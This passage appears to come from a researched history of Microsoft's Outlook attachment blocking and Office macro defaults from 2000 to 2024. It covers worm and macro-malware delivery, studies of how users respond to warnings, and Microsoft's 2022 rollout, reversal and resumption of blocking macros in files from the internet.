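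Bekker's report on the test version names 13 companies with affected products, among them Palm, Novell and the maker of the BlackBerry. Mosher put the number of Outlook add-ins at several hundred, not counting programs that companies had written for themselves. Some of these programs, such as those that tracked a firm's customers, were essential to its business. Mosher advised companies not to install the update until they had worked out the administrator settings. Mosher ran Slipstick Systems, one of the 13 companies, and so had an interest in the matter, but the advice was reasonable because the patch was so hard to remove.

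Some of the damage was accidental. Internet Explorer's command for emailing a link to the current page sent the link as an internet shortcut, a Level 1 type, so the recipient got a message with nothing to click on. PowerPoint slides sent as email messages lost their animations because a script file controlled the animations.

The worst unintended effect was on disabled users. To stop programs from pressing Outlook's Send button, Microsoft blocked the method that voice input software, on-screen keyboards and switch devices used to press it. Microsoft (2001) explained in a one-page note that the makers of these aids could send a keyboard shortcut such as Alt+S instead, but the note is dated September 2001, 15 months after the release.

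There seems to be no estimate of how much extra work all this caused. Computer Economics, a research firm, did estimate the damage from the first attack, at more than $15 billion, but that figure is doubtful.

### Programs that answer the prompts

In 2001 Scott Studer and Martin Carlisle, who taught at the US Air Force Academy, published a paper on how to defeat the Object Model Guard. According to Redmond Channel Partner, they had two main objections to the guard. It relied on the user's judgement, although users were likely to click Yes by reflex, and a malicious program could hide the dialog and answer it before the user saw anything.

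Microsoft had foreseen the trick and, according to its article for developers, blocked SendKeys, a scripting command that imitates key presses, from certain Outlook dialogs so that malicious programs could not dismiss the warnings. Slipstick Systems' *Outlook Email Security Update* notes that Studer and Carlisle still got through with a script that used SendKeys. When they first reported the weakness, Microsoft had replied that no script could exploit it. It said an attacker would need a compiled program on the victim's computer, which would be a far more serious problem than a bypassed dialog.

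Their script disproved Microsoft's claim about scripts. The rest of the reply is true for the owner of the computer, since a program that is already running can delete files without using Outlook. It is less convincing for everyone else, because the guard was meant to confine a worm to one machine by stopping it from sending mail.

Studer and Carlisle suggested several repairs, including a dialog that always stays on top of other windows and a different key combination for each approval. Only Microsoft could have built most of them into Outlook.

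Programs could also bypass the dialog by sending mail through Collaboration Data Objects, a separate set of commands that came with Outlook. The update removed these commands from Outlook 98 but could not remove them from Outlook 2000, so Microsoft recommended that people uninstall them by hand and offered another update to restrict them.

Meanwhile, legitimate users were bypassing the guard on their own computers. Slipstick Systems lists Express ClickYes, a free program that automatically pressed the buttons in the guard's prompts, and several tools that let developers avoid the prompts. Someone who sent a weekly newsletter by mail merge had good reason to install a program like ClickYes. While running, it could presumably approve a worm's request too.

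### From optional download to default

The June 2000 update was an optional download, and Outlook 2000 users first had to install Service Release 1, a package of fixes for Office. Microsoft said in its announcement that nearly a million customers had downloaded that package in its first eight weeks. One download could serve a whole company, so the number of computers may have been much higher, but Outlook had millions of users. DeMarco expected many people to skip the update to keep their attachments, and thought some IT departments would hold it back for fear of a revolt. The update also did not cover Outlook Express, a cut-down version of Outlook that computer magazines often gave away on their cover discs.

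Frank Prince, an analyst at Forrester, predicted in June 2000 that the episode would change the defaults software makers shipped. He argued that most email programs already had security features, but that these were going unused.

At Microsoft this took about a year. Outlook 2002, released in 2001, had the attachment block, the Object Model Guard and the Restricted Sites zone built in and switched on, and users could not uninstall them. Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* says Microsoft also included the update in Service Pack 2 for Office 2000, so people who installed the service pack for other reasons got the block too.

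The built-in version was more flexible for individuals. In *I am the only person*, an April blog post, Dash (2001) complains about a "save me from myself" fix that made it nearly impossible to receive a program by email. Dash had already found the solution, a tool from Mosher that let Outlook 2002 users choose which file types to unblock. Slipstick Systems explains that unblocking a file type moved it from Level 1 to Level 2, so the user still had to save the file before opening it, and that administrators could prevent the change. Individuals got an override that Sinofsky had refused them a year earlier, but it took some effort to find.

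Most people probably renamed the file or put it in a .zip archive, which were the easier methods Slipstick Systems recommended.

Microsoft later extended the blocked list. Service Pack 3 for Office 2000 added eight file types to the original 38, mostly for database programs and Unix scripts. The list had reached 71 types by Outlook 2003, according to Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*. Microsoft removed few types from the list, although a later build of Outlook 2002 stopped blocking a shortcut format for Windows Media files.

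Microsoft later expanded the guard's prompts in some cases and reduced them in others. At first a program could read the text of a message without a prompt, although the text often contains addresses. Outlook 2003 added a prompt for this, and a service pack brought it to Outlook 2002. Microsoft's *Description of the developer-related security changes in Outlook 2002 Service Pack 3* lists several spam filters among the programs the new prompt interrupted, since they have to read messages to do their job. But Outlook 2003 also began to trust many add-ins by default, as Microsoft told developers. According to Slipstick Systems, users of Outlook 2007 and later should rarely see the prompts if their antivirus software is up to date.

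Microsoft kept expanding the block while finding ways to show the prompts less often, probably because the block rarely affected most people, whereas the prompts interrupted anyone who used a program that worked with Outlook. By 2004 Lemson could not imagine a customer running without some form of attachment blocking.

### Effect on later worms

The update was well designed to stop the method that Melissa and ILOVEYOU had used. Slipstick Systems' *Protecting Outlook against Viruses* says that viruses can no longer spread by automating Outlook. Slipstick's specialists dealt with Outlook's users for years, but "no longer" is too strong for the version released in 2000, given what Studer and Carlisle had demonstrated.

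Microsoft also said in a 2001 security bulletin about a newly found Outlook flaw that anyone with the update was safe from attacks that used the flaw by email. Microsoft had not written the update to address this flaw, so the case shows an advantage of restricting whole classes of behaviour. The evidence is Microsoft's own analysis of what an attacker could do, not a record of attacks that failed.

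Early in 2001 the Anna Kournikova worm spread by email as a .vbs script. Updated copies of Outlook had been blocking that file type since the previous June, so the worm must have spread mostly through computers without the update. Its success shows that offering the block as an optional download left many computers unprotected, but it is weak evidence about how well the block worked where people had it.

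Worm writers could also bypass Outlook. Writing about 2004, Lemson said that a virus running on a computer no longer needed an email program, because it could collect addresses from saved web pages and send its own mail. To test how hard this was, the Outlook team had held a contest to write programs that emailed one of the test managers. Lemson's entry, which had about 11 lines of code and took ten minutes to write, connected directly to a mail server. The winning program signed itself up for a webmail account and sent the message from there.

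The Object Model Guard protected the addresses stored in Outlook, but it did nothing else against a worm with its own mail software. Lemson says the team had always expected this and wanted at least to make sure that Outlook was not at fault. That was a sensible aim for Microsoft's reputation, but it did little for people whose inboxes filled up with worms sent without Outlook.

The attachment block held up better because it acted before a worm could run. A worm that carries its own mail software still needs someone to run it, and a user of Outlook 2002 could not open an .exe or .vbs file from a message without first changing a setting. The number of infections this prevented is unknown. Estimating it would require infection rates for similar computers with and without the block, because companies were also improving their virus scanners and filtering mail on their servers in those years.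 Attackers could also still send file types that Outlook did not block, including .zip archives and Word documents with macros.

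## 2001–2021: Office macros stay one click away

When Outlook let a Word document through, Office's macro setting determined whether its macros could run. Office XP, released in May 2001, was set to High by default in every application, so it ran macros only if someone had digitally signed them. Jeanne Sheldon, a director in the Office team, told Microsoft (2002) in an interview that this spared people a decision that was "really impossible for the average user to make". She said that knowing the sender didn't help, because the sender might be forwarding someone else's file without knowing what macros it contained.

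In Office 2007 Microsoft gave that decision back to the user.

| Version | Default macro setting | What happened to a stranger's unsigned macro |
|---|---|---|
| Office XP (2001) | High | Office disabled it and offered no button to run it |
| Office 2003 | High | The same |
| Office 2007 | Disable with notification | Office disabled it, but the user could enable it from a bar above the document |
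| Office 2010 | Disable with notification | The user could enable it with one click on "Enable Content", after leaving Protected View if the file came from the internet |
| Office 2016 | Disable with notification | The same, unless an administrator had turned on a new blocking policy |

The entry for 2010 comes from Microsoft's *Plan security settings for VBA macros for Office 2010*, and Microsoft's *Plan security settings for VBA macros in Office 2016* gives the same default. Office 2003 is slightly harder to confirm, because Microsoft's *General Office Security* explains the levels without naming the default. Sovereign (2005), in *Microsoft Office XP/2003 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, a paper for the US National Security Agency, gives it as High, and so does the University of Houston's *How do I disable Macros in Microsoft Office?*

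The default macro setting in Office 2007 was roughly the old Medium, a change that is easy to miss because the new setting had "disable" in its name. Microsoft's security overview for Office 2007 includes a conversion table for administrators moving from Office 2003. Those who had used Medium could leave the new settings alone, while those who had used High had to change them.

The same overview explains that most IT professionals had chosen a middle ground in which Office asked users whether to enable macros. That matches the Medium setting, so if Microsoft was right, many organisations had already lowered the strict default, though the overview gives no figures. It also says that users enabled macros in a file from the internet as readily as in one from a colleague.

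Microsoft decided to prompt users less. Previously, users had to answer a dialog before the document opened. Office 2007 opened the document immediately with its macros off and showed a notice in a bar at the top, which people who only wanted to read could ignore. This was an improvement on the Medium setting, but people whose Office had been set to High could now run unsigned macros from strangers, which High had blocked.

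### New file types, Protected View and "Enable Content"

Office 2007 also introduced separate file types for documents with macros. The new standard formats, .docx, .xlsx and .pptx, cannot store macros, so a user who wants to keep a macro has to save the file as .docm, .xlsm or .pptm. In *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, an article for the antivirus company Sophos, Ducklin (2022) counts this among Microsoft's useful changes because it made macro-free documents easier to separate, which saved virus scanners much of the work of searching for macros.

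The new names helped scanners and mail filters more than they helped recipients. Office still opened the old .doc and .xls formats, which might or might not contain macros, so attackers could keep using a file type that looked ordinary.

To enable a macro in Office 2007, users clicked "Options" on the bar, selected "Enable this content" in a dialog that described the risk, and clicked OK. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, a post for CERT, considers that design reasonable. Office 2010 replaced those steps with a single "Enable Content" button on the bar. Users saw an explanation of the risk only if they clicked the words "Macros have been disabled", which did not look like a link. Even Dormann, who was comparing these warnings as part of his job, noticed the link only when the post was nearly finished.

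Office 2010 also added Protected View. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* describes it as a sandbox, an isolated environment where the user can read a document but its macros cannot run. Files from the internet opened in Protected View and stayed there until the user clicked "Enable Editing". Microsoft's *Plan security for Office 2010* presents Protected View as a defence against exploits, attacks that use a bug in the software. Macro attacks do not need a bug, and for macros Protected View added one more click, on a second yellow bar that looked much like the first.

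### Why macro malware came back

Macro malware was rare for much of this period. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* describes a lull from 2000 to 2005, a surge in 2006, and then another lull. There were about 19,000 detections in April 2006 and 22,000 in September. In April 2014 the company found Word macros spreading ZeuS, which steals information. By November macros were also spreading Dridex, which targeted people who banked online.

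Trend Micro attributes the second lull to new security measures by Microsoft. The default cannot be the reason, because Microsoft had loosened it in 2007. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) suggests that crime had become a business, and that criminals wanted to record keystrokes and intercept web traffic, which macros could not do. But Sovereign had written in 2005 that a macro had full access to Windows' system functions. Perhaps compiled programs were easier to work with, as long as people would run them.

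By about 2012, people were less willing to run programs they received by email. According to Check Point Research, even the least technical users had heard countless times not to do so. Attackers went back to macros, but used them only to download the malicious program.

1. The victim received a Word document that appeared to be an invoice or a court summons.
2. The document opened with its macros off. Instead of an invoice, the victim saw a message explaining that they had to click "Enable Editing" and "Enable Content" to view it, often with an arrow pointing to the button.
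3. Once the victim clicked, the macro downloaded the real malware and started it.

Unlike Concept and Melissa, these macros usually did not copy themselves. Ducklin notes that Microsoft had made it harder for a macro to write itself into other files, which helped kill off true macro viruses. This change did not affect criminals who prepared the document and mailed it to every victim themselves.

A macro was also more dependable than an exploit. Dormann points out that a macro works wherever Office does, while an exploit may work only on certain versions of Windows and Office. His demonstration needed one line of code to start the Windows calculator from a Word document. Microsoft can patch the bug behind an exploit once it knows about it, and an unknown bug costs more than an ordinary criminal campaign is likely to earn. Security specialists jokingly called the new method "CVE-0", after the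 CVE numbers used to catalogue vulnerabilities, because it relied on the user's willingness to click.

Good figures for the return are scarce, and Trend Micro gives no count for 2014. In March 2016 Microsoft reported that 98% of the Office-targeted threats its email protection service detected at businesses used macros, but cautioned that these detections were not necessarily infections. The percentage shows that attackers targeting Office preferred macros, but without the total number of threats it doesn't show how much they used them. Check Point Research began an automated search for documents with malicious macros in early 2015 and had found hundreds of thousands by 2022. Most of them downloaded Emotet. *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues, 2021) reports that US and German agencies classed Emotet as the most dangerous malware in the world.

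*Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016), from the US government agency CISA, warned the public about the resurgence. Antivirus software gave incomplete protection. Many of the documents Check Point Research collected had no detections on VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products. Check Point looked for pictures with text asking readers to enable macros, and attackers responded by altering the pictures so that people could still read the text but recognition software could not.

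### Why people click through warnings

The best evidence from the period, which concerns web browsers, shows that users heed some warnings, although many security specialists took the success of these documents as proof that users ignore them all. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Chrome and Firefox collected from consenting users to study how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during normal browsing. It covered malware warnings (for sites that spread malware), phishing warnings (for sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords) and SSL warnings (for connections the browser cannot verify as secure). The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

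| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, people had heeded warnings far less often. In one by Dhamija and colleagues, summarised by Akhawe and Felt, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it. Part of the difference comes from better warnings and part from the laboratory setting. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated another laboratory experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

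Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks explains the gap between the browsers' SSL warnings, even though Firefox required three clicks to get past its warning and Chrome only one. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet people got past Chrome's more often. About 85% of people who made the first two clicks in Firefox's SSL warning also made the third, so most people seem to decide once and then make whatever clicks remain.

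Part of the gap came from browser design. Firefox remembered an exception, while Chrome showed its warning on every visit. Chrome also allowed no click-through on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Repetition may also have contributed. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL error 82% of the time, and about half of them did so within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, the figures were 57% and 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue, although people may also have had different reasons to trust the sites.

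Two years later Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, reported on a redesign of Chrome's warning. They wrote the new warning in plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and reduced the unsafe one to a grey text link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". After Google released it, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. The layout led more people to take the safe option, even though surveys showed that they still did not understand the threat.

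Office 2010 did almost exactly the reverse, making the unsafe choice the one prominent button, which users had to leave alone to stay safe. The explanation was behind an unmarked link. Even in Chrome, which had a visible "Help me understand" button, users clicked it on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

Gutfleisch and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of how people respond to Office's own macro warnings. They asked 36 people in Germany to play an executive assistant and work through 14 emails on a remote computer, supposedly to test the speed of an Outlook add-in. Some of the emails were phishing attempts, and some of the attachments contained macros. Beforehand, participants received the fictional company's IT guidelines and learned that it had recently suffered a security breach. Even so, 23 of the 36 (63.9%) enabled at least one macro unnecessarily.

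Gutfleisch and colleagues blame this partly on Protected View. Users had to click "Enable Editing" for ordinary work, then clicked "Enable Content" out of the same habit. If that is right, Protected View weakened the macro warning that followed it. But the study was small and recruited friends of friends. Every participant saw the same sequence of warnings, with no comparison group that saw only the macro warning, so the study could not measure the habit. Participants may also have been careless because the computer was not theirs, a bias Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found.

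A better macro warning would probably have helped, though perhaps not as much as the browser results suggest. The browsers' malware warnings were almost always correct, so users had little reason to distrust them. SSL warnings were often false alarms, and so were macro warnings for anyone who used macros at work. A criminal can also profit even if very few people click through a warning. If 10,000 people saw an Office warning as effective as Firefox's malware warning, about 720 would still run the macro.

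### The 2016 policy

In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy that removed the button. When it was turned on, Word, Excel and PowerPoint 2016 blocked macros in files with the Mark of the Web, the label that Windows gives files from the internet, even for users who had chosen to enable all macros. Users saw a notice that their administrator had blocked the macros, and they could not run them from the document. The exceptions were files in a Trusted Location, files that had previously been trusted, and files from the organisation's own cloud storage.

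Microsoft illustrated the policy with a fictional employee called James, who receives a malicious document, believes its instructions and leaves Protected View. The policy then blocks the macro. Unlike the warnings, it was designed to protect people who had already been fooled.

The policy was off by default, and Office's own security menu had no equivalent. Administrators could turn it on only through Group Policy, the Windows system for imposing settings on an organisation's computers. Microsoft's planning guide says that organisations with "highly restrictive security environments" typically used the policy. The guide advises against it for any organisation whose essential business depended on macros in files from the internet.

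According to Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection*, the most common request from customers was to extend the policy to Office 2013, and Microsoft did so in September 2016. Microsoft does not seem to have published how many organisations turned the policy on. Check Point Research argues for changing the default because such a policy does nothing for people without an IT department. It imagines Jessica, a 17-year-old with a free antivirus program, no firewall and no security policy, and concludes that only Microsoft could protect her.

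### Why Microsoft did not block sooner

Microsoft kept macros one click away mainly because businesses relied on them. In its overview of Office 2007, it argued that disabling macros usually makes workers less productive, which hurts the company's finances. In its guide for Office 2010, it warned that if an administrator blocks unsigned macros, documents lose all the functions those macros provided unless users move the files to a trusted location.

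Ducklin also reports a commercial reason. For years, the security industry had asked Microsoft to let customers install Office without VBA, or at least to ship it with VBA turned off. Microsoft replied that users and reviewers judge a product by what it does when they first open it. With macros off, it argued, Office would get a reputation as a cheap package without macro support, and competitors would benefit. Ducklin worked for an antivirus company and admits to simplifying, but the account fits what Microsoft's Lisa Gurry said in 2000 about the fear of making Outlook less appealing.

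The critics' strongest argument is that few people needed macros. Ducklin says that the vast majority of users did not need them but could not remove them. Dormann imagines an organisation of 10,000 people in which only ten, all in finance, use macros, and only in Excel. Dormann argues that it makes no sense to let the other 9,990 run them. The organisation should disable macros without notification everywhere except in those ten people's copies of Excel, and allow only signed macros there.

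These numbers are invented, and the real share surely varied a lot between companies. An administrator who wanted to follow the advice first had to find out who used macros and for what. Microsoft offered a reporting tool that listed documents containing VBA, but only organisations that had already set it up could use it. For many administrators, leaving the default alone would have been less work than changing it, and less likely to break the finance department's spreadsheets.

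Microsoft's productivity argument is also weaker for macros from the internet than for macros in general. The High setting had blocked unsigned macros from colleagues as well as strangers, so organisations had reason to lower it. Blocking only macros in files from outside would have left most internal work unaffected. Microsoft's own overview of Office 2007 makes this distinction, describing users' habit of enabling macros as acceptable for low-risk internal documents but not for files from the internet.

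Blocking macros in files from the internet would still have broken some legitimate work, such as a supplier's order form with a macro in it. But Office could identify these files by 2010, when it began opening them in Protected View. Microsoft didn't offer administrators a macro block based on the same information until 2016, and that block was still off by default at the end of 2021.

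## 2022–2024: Office blocks macros in files from the internet

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced in *Helping users stay safe* (Kellie_msft, 2022) that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Until then, only organisations that had turned on the optional 2016 policy had this protection. The change applied to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio on Windows. Users who opened such a file would see a red bar with a "Learn More" button, which led to a help page, instead of the "Enable Content" button.

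Tom Gallagher, who managed engineering for Office security, said in the announcement that many attackers were still sending documents and luring people into enabling malicious macros. Google had reduced clicks on Chrome's warnings by redesigning them. Microsoft instead removed the option to enable macros from within the document and kept only the override in the file's properties.

A few months earlier, Microsoft had started to turn off XLM macros, the oldest kind in Excel. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft to disable old-school macros to shield users from attacks*, testers of early Office versions would get the change first, most other subscribers in early November, and companies on a monthly update schedule in December. Security researchers were already asking Microsoft to do the same to VBA macros. That was a much bigger request, because VBA had replaced XLM in the 1990s and far more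 businesses presumably depended on it.

### The Mark of the Web

To treat files from the internet differently, Office needs a record of where each file came from. Windows provides this by attaching the Mark of the Web to browser downloads and email attachments. The mark includes a zone number: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Windows marks only files from zones 3 and 4, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. Office blocks macros in files marked 3 but not in files marked 2.

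Most users never see the label because Windows stores it separately from the file's contents. Users can view the zone number in Notepad by typing `notepad invoice.xlsm:Zone.Identifier` at a command prompt. The label requires NTFS, the file system Windows normally uses, so a file loses it when copied to a memory stick with the older FAT32 format.

The mark records where a file came from, not what its macros do. A supplier's order form and a criminal's fake invoice both get a 3 if they arrive by email from outside. Office does not have to judge the code, so the rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute.

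### How Office decides

When a user opens a marked file with macros, Office runs a series of checks and stops at the first one that determines whether the macros can run. Microsoft's guide lists the checks in this order.

1. Trusted Location. If the file is in one of these exempted folders, Office runs the macros.
2. Trusted signature. If a publisher whose certificate the computer already trusts has signed the macros, Office runs them.
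3. Policy. If an administrator policy allows or blocks such macros, Office follows it.
4. Earlier trust. If the user clicked "Enable Content" in this file before the new default arrived, Office runs the macros.
5. Block. Office disables the macros and shows the red bar.

Microsoft changed only the last step. Previously, Office applied the general macro setting to any file that reached this step, which by default meant showing the warning with the "Enable Content" button. In versions sold as a one-time purchase, such as Office 2019, Office looks for a policy only after checking whether the user has already trusted the file. If a user enabled a file's macros years ago, they can therefore still run after an administrator sets a policy to block them.

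Suppose a bookkeeper receives an email from outside the company with a workbook called invoice.xlsm attached. Windows labels the file as zone 3, meaning it came from the internet. The bookkeeper opens it, Excel shows it in Protected View, and the bookkeeper clicks "Enable Editing". Excel then goes through its list of checks and blocks the macros, because the file is not in a Trusted Location, nobody has signed the macros, the company has set no policy, and the bookkeeper has never opened this file before.

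To run the macros anyway, the bookkeeper has to save the attachment, find it in File Explorer, right-click it, choose "Properties", tick "Unblock" at the bottom of the General tab, click OK and open the file again. Unblocking the file deletes the mark, so Office then treats the workbook like any other unmarked file.

Now suppose the sender puts the same workbook in a OneDrive folder that the two companies share, and the bookkeeper's computer synchronises that folder. According to Microsoft's guide, files downloaded by the OneDrive sync program have no Mark of the Web. The new block therefore does not apply, and Excel falls back on the general macro setting, which by default still shows a warning and lets the bookkeeper run the code by clicking "Enable Content".

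On the help page behind the "Learn More" button, *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, Microsoft tells people who trust an emailed file that they can get past the block by saving it to OneDrive before opening it. That takes less effort than finding the "Unblock" box, and an attacker could presumably put the same instruction in an email.

A file on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files within an organisation, has no mark if the user opens it by selecting "Open in Desktop App" on the SharePoint site. If the user downloads it through a browser, it may get one, depending on which zone Windows assigns the site to.

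Marks on attachments sent between colleagues were also hard to predict. In October 2022 a user reported under Microsoft's announcement that a colleague's attachment normally arrived without a mark, but was marked if it had been sent outside the company and back. That seemed sensible, but the user was annoyed that some colleagues on the same email system got marks on the same attachments. A Microsoft employee confirmed that internal mail should normally have no mark and said that Outlook might apply further rules of its own.

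### The rollout and the reversal

Microsoft updates subscribers' copies of Office through several channels, some faster than others. Microsoft released the new default first to the preview version of the Current Channel, which is for people who want to test changes early, and then to the Current Channel itself, which subscribers get unless someone chooses another. The Stack (2022) dates the second step to 6 June, based on a schedule that Microsoft later took down. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Rolls Back Blocking Office VBA Macros By Default* dates the reversal to 30 June. The other dates come from Microsoft's guide.

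| Date | Where the block took effect |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2022 | Current Channel (Preview) |
| 6 June 2022 | Current Channel, until the reversal on 30 June |
| 27 July 2022 | Current Channel, second attempt |
| 11 October 2022 | Monthly Enterprise Channel and the preview of the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel |
| 10 January 2023 | Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel |
| 14 February 2023 | Publisher |
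| 13 August 2024 | Project |

Microsoft announced the change four months before it reached the Current Channel, but many people evidently missed it. According to cloudscout.one (2022), which archives Microsoft's notices to administrators, Microsoft created a second notice on 17 June, 11 days after the block reached the Current Channel. Vince Hardwick, whose company supplies customers with a toolkit built on macros, first heard of the change in mid-June. His company then hurried to buy a certificate to sign its code.

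Hardwick also discovered the reversal. On 6 July Hardwick tried to show the new red bar in a video about the toolkit and could not make it appear. BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022) reproduces Hardwick's comment describing the tests. Hardwick made a small workbook with a macro, uploaded it to cloud storage, deleted the original and downloaded it again with its mark intact. Excel showed the old warning with the "Enable Content" button. The same thing happened with a copy from SharePoint, a copy sent by email and someone else's workbook, downloaded from a trustworthy source and never before opened on that computer.

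Hardwick asked in a comment on Microsoft's announcement whether the company had undone the change. Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022) notes that Angela Robertson, a Microsoft employee, answered within nine minutes. Robertson confirmed the rollback and apologised that Microsoft had started it before telling anyone. Administrators got a notice on 7 July. On 8 July Microsoft added a note to its public announcement, calling the reversal temporary and promising to make the new default permanent for all users.

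For about six days, people in the Current Channel were without a protection they might have been relying on, and Microsoft had not told them. This could hardly have happened with the Outlook update of 2000. By 2022 Microsoft could change defaults on subscribers' computers remotely, which brought the block to far more people than an optional download would have, but also let Microsoft withdraw it silently. Organisations that had set the 2016 policy themselves kept their block throughout.

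### What stopped working

Microsoft has never published a list of the complaints. Its documentation and users' public comments give a fair idea of what they were, but not of how many people had each problem.

Shared network drives caused some of the worst trouble. Windows could treat a file server in the same building as part of the internet if users reached it by its IP address. Security Boulevard's *STUPID Microsoft U-Turn* (2022) quotes someone who had put a workbook with macros on an office server so that co-workers could update a stock list. After a software update, Excel blocked the macros. The file's properties had no "Unblock" box, and Excel would not accept the server's address as a Trusted Location.

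Microsoft's guide confirms that the "Unblock" box is sometimes missing for files on a network share. Ticking the box also does nothing if Windows treats the share as part of the internet. Users instead had to add the server to the trusted sites or the local intranet zone in Windows' Internet Options, where few office workers would have thought to look. VentureBeat (2022) also reports that some users could not find the "Unblock" option and therefore could not run their macros.

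Cloud storage caused a similar problem. Ducklin (2022) explains in *Office macro security* that many organisations had come to treat external servers, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive, as internal, but had not configured Windows to do the same. When an employee downloaded a colleague's spreadsheet from one of these servers, Office blocked its macros as if the file had come from a stranger.

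Templates and add-ins from the internet stopped working too. A template is a file from which users create new documents, and an add-in gives an Office program extra functions. Users could install a marked add-in, but Office disabled it. Signing the code solved this for PowerPoint add-ins but not for Excel add-ins, because a 2016 security fix had already stopped Excel from accepting signatures on marked add-ins. Users of Excel add-ins had to remove the mark or put the file in a Trusted Location.

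Companies that sent customers spreadsheets with macros could not get around the block unless the customers agreed to trust them. In December 2022, someone whose whole business was creating Excel reports commented on Microsoft's announcement that clients complained about the block every day. In June 2023, another user asked for a way to trust particular senders, so that people such as accountants could keep emailing workbooks with macros. A Microsoft employee replied a few days later that Office blocked macros from outside the organisation by design.

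Hardwick's company had paid for its signing certificate partly to reassure its clients' IT departments, and signing had become its main way of getting its product past Office's default block on macros. In June 2023 Hardwick urgently asked Microsoft whether a newly reported attack, which forged signatures on Office documents, also worked on signed macros. If it did, Hardwick wrote, the damage to the business would be severe.

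Small firms had fewer ways to adapt. One commenter, quoted by The Stack, welcomed the reversal and predicted that small and medium-sized businesses would "implode" if Microsoft restored the block unchanged. The commenter thought the Mark of the Web was for "advanced teams" and that Microsoft was designing for companies with many IT staff. The complaint was exaggerated but had some basis, because a small firm on the business edition could not use an administrator policy and had to solve the problem on each computer.

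### Objections to the reversal

Security specialists were dismayed by the reversal. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, had said in February that about a quarter of ransomware attacks began with macros. He gave the Office team credit for trying and called the block the most effective single change Microsoft could have made to address a real security problem of its own. Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had lost count of the campaigns that used macros to install malware on the computers of activists and civil society groups. Ian McShane of the security company Arctic Wolf told VentureBeat that, whatever the reason for the reversal, Office users were less safe than they had been a week earlier.

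Some people who earned their living from macros also supported the block. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), by the Access developer Mike Wolfe, calls the policy sound and describes documents with VBA as a significant threat. It adds that Microsoft clearly had not expected such rage from users. Hardwick, whose company had just spent money adapting to the block, objected mainly that Microsoft removed it without an announcement, and called this "very poor product management".

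Microsoft attributed the reversal only to "feedback". When the news site Bleeping Computer asked for more, a spokesperson said the company had nothing more to share. Office Watch guessed that the cause was a serious bug. It argued that any large customer who disliked the block could have turned it off by policy, so complaints alone would not have forced Microsoft to withdraw it for everyone.

The argument has a weakness, because customers on the business edition did not have those policies. Microsoft's next step also suggests that complaints led to the pause. On 20 July it announced that it was resuming the rollout, and the only changes it described were to its documentation for users and administrators. Its two examples of the new guidance were what to do with files on SharePoint and on network shares, the same two problems that users had described in public. Microsoft could also have fixed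 a bug without mentioning it, since the block returned in a later version of Office, but nothing it published suggests this.

### The second attempt

Microsoft resumed the block on 27 July, according to both its own guide and *Yes, Microsoft Will Still Block VBA Macros by Default* (Thurrott, 2022). The block had been off for just under four weeks. Companies on the Monthly Enterprise Channel got it in October instead of July, as originally scheduled. The Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, which many cautious organisations use, still got it in January 2023, as Microsoft had planned before the reversal.

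After the backlash of 2000, Microsoft had to build controls for administrators. In 2022 the controls already existed, and Microsoft mainly had to explain them. If the second attempt needed only better instructions, Microsoft could have written them during the months of preview. One possible reason it didn't is that the people who test Office early are not the ones who keep a stock list on an old file server.

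The new guide lists ways to allow each kind of blocked file. In its help page for ordinary users, Microsoft first tries to talk them out of unblocking a file. It asks whether they were expecting a file with macros and whether a stranger is encouraging them to enable the content, and it points out that no legitimate company makes customers open an Excel file to cancel an order. The unblocking instructions come afterward, whereas the old warning put the button for enabling content first.

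Many of the remedies exempt much more than one file. An administrator who lists a server as a trusted site gives it extra permissions throughout Windows, not only in Office, and anyone who can save files on that server can then share macros with colleagues without Office blocking them. Trusting a publisher covers everything signed with the same certificate, as it did in Office 2000. Microsoft warns about both and advises companies to use Trusted Locations sparingly.

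The "Unblock" box is the narrow remedy, but it is also the most tedious for people who use macros regularly. Someone who gets a new report from the same supplier every week has to unblock 52 files a year or trust a whole folder once. Microsoft's guide suggests a Trusted Location for such recurring reports. Under this default, the heaviest users of macros therefore have the strongest reason to make a broad exception. Microsoft has published no figures on exemptions, so the number who did so is unknown.

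An administrator could also restore the old warning with "Enable Content" by setting the 2016 policy to "Disabled". Microsoft advised against doing this permanently but accepted it as a temporary measure while a company tested the effect of blocking macros on its work. cloudscout.one's *MC322553* (2022) quotes Microsoft's July notice, in which Microsoft told administrators that the change would not affect any organisation that had ever enabled or disabled the policy. The new default therefore applied to those who had never made a decision about macros, including nearly everyone at home.

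### Where the block does not apply

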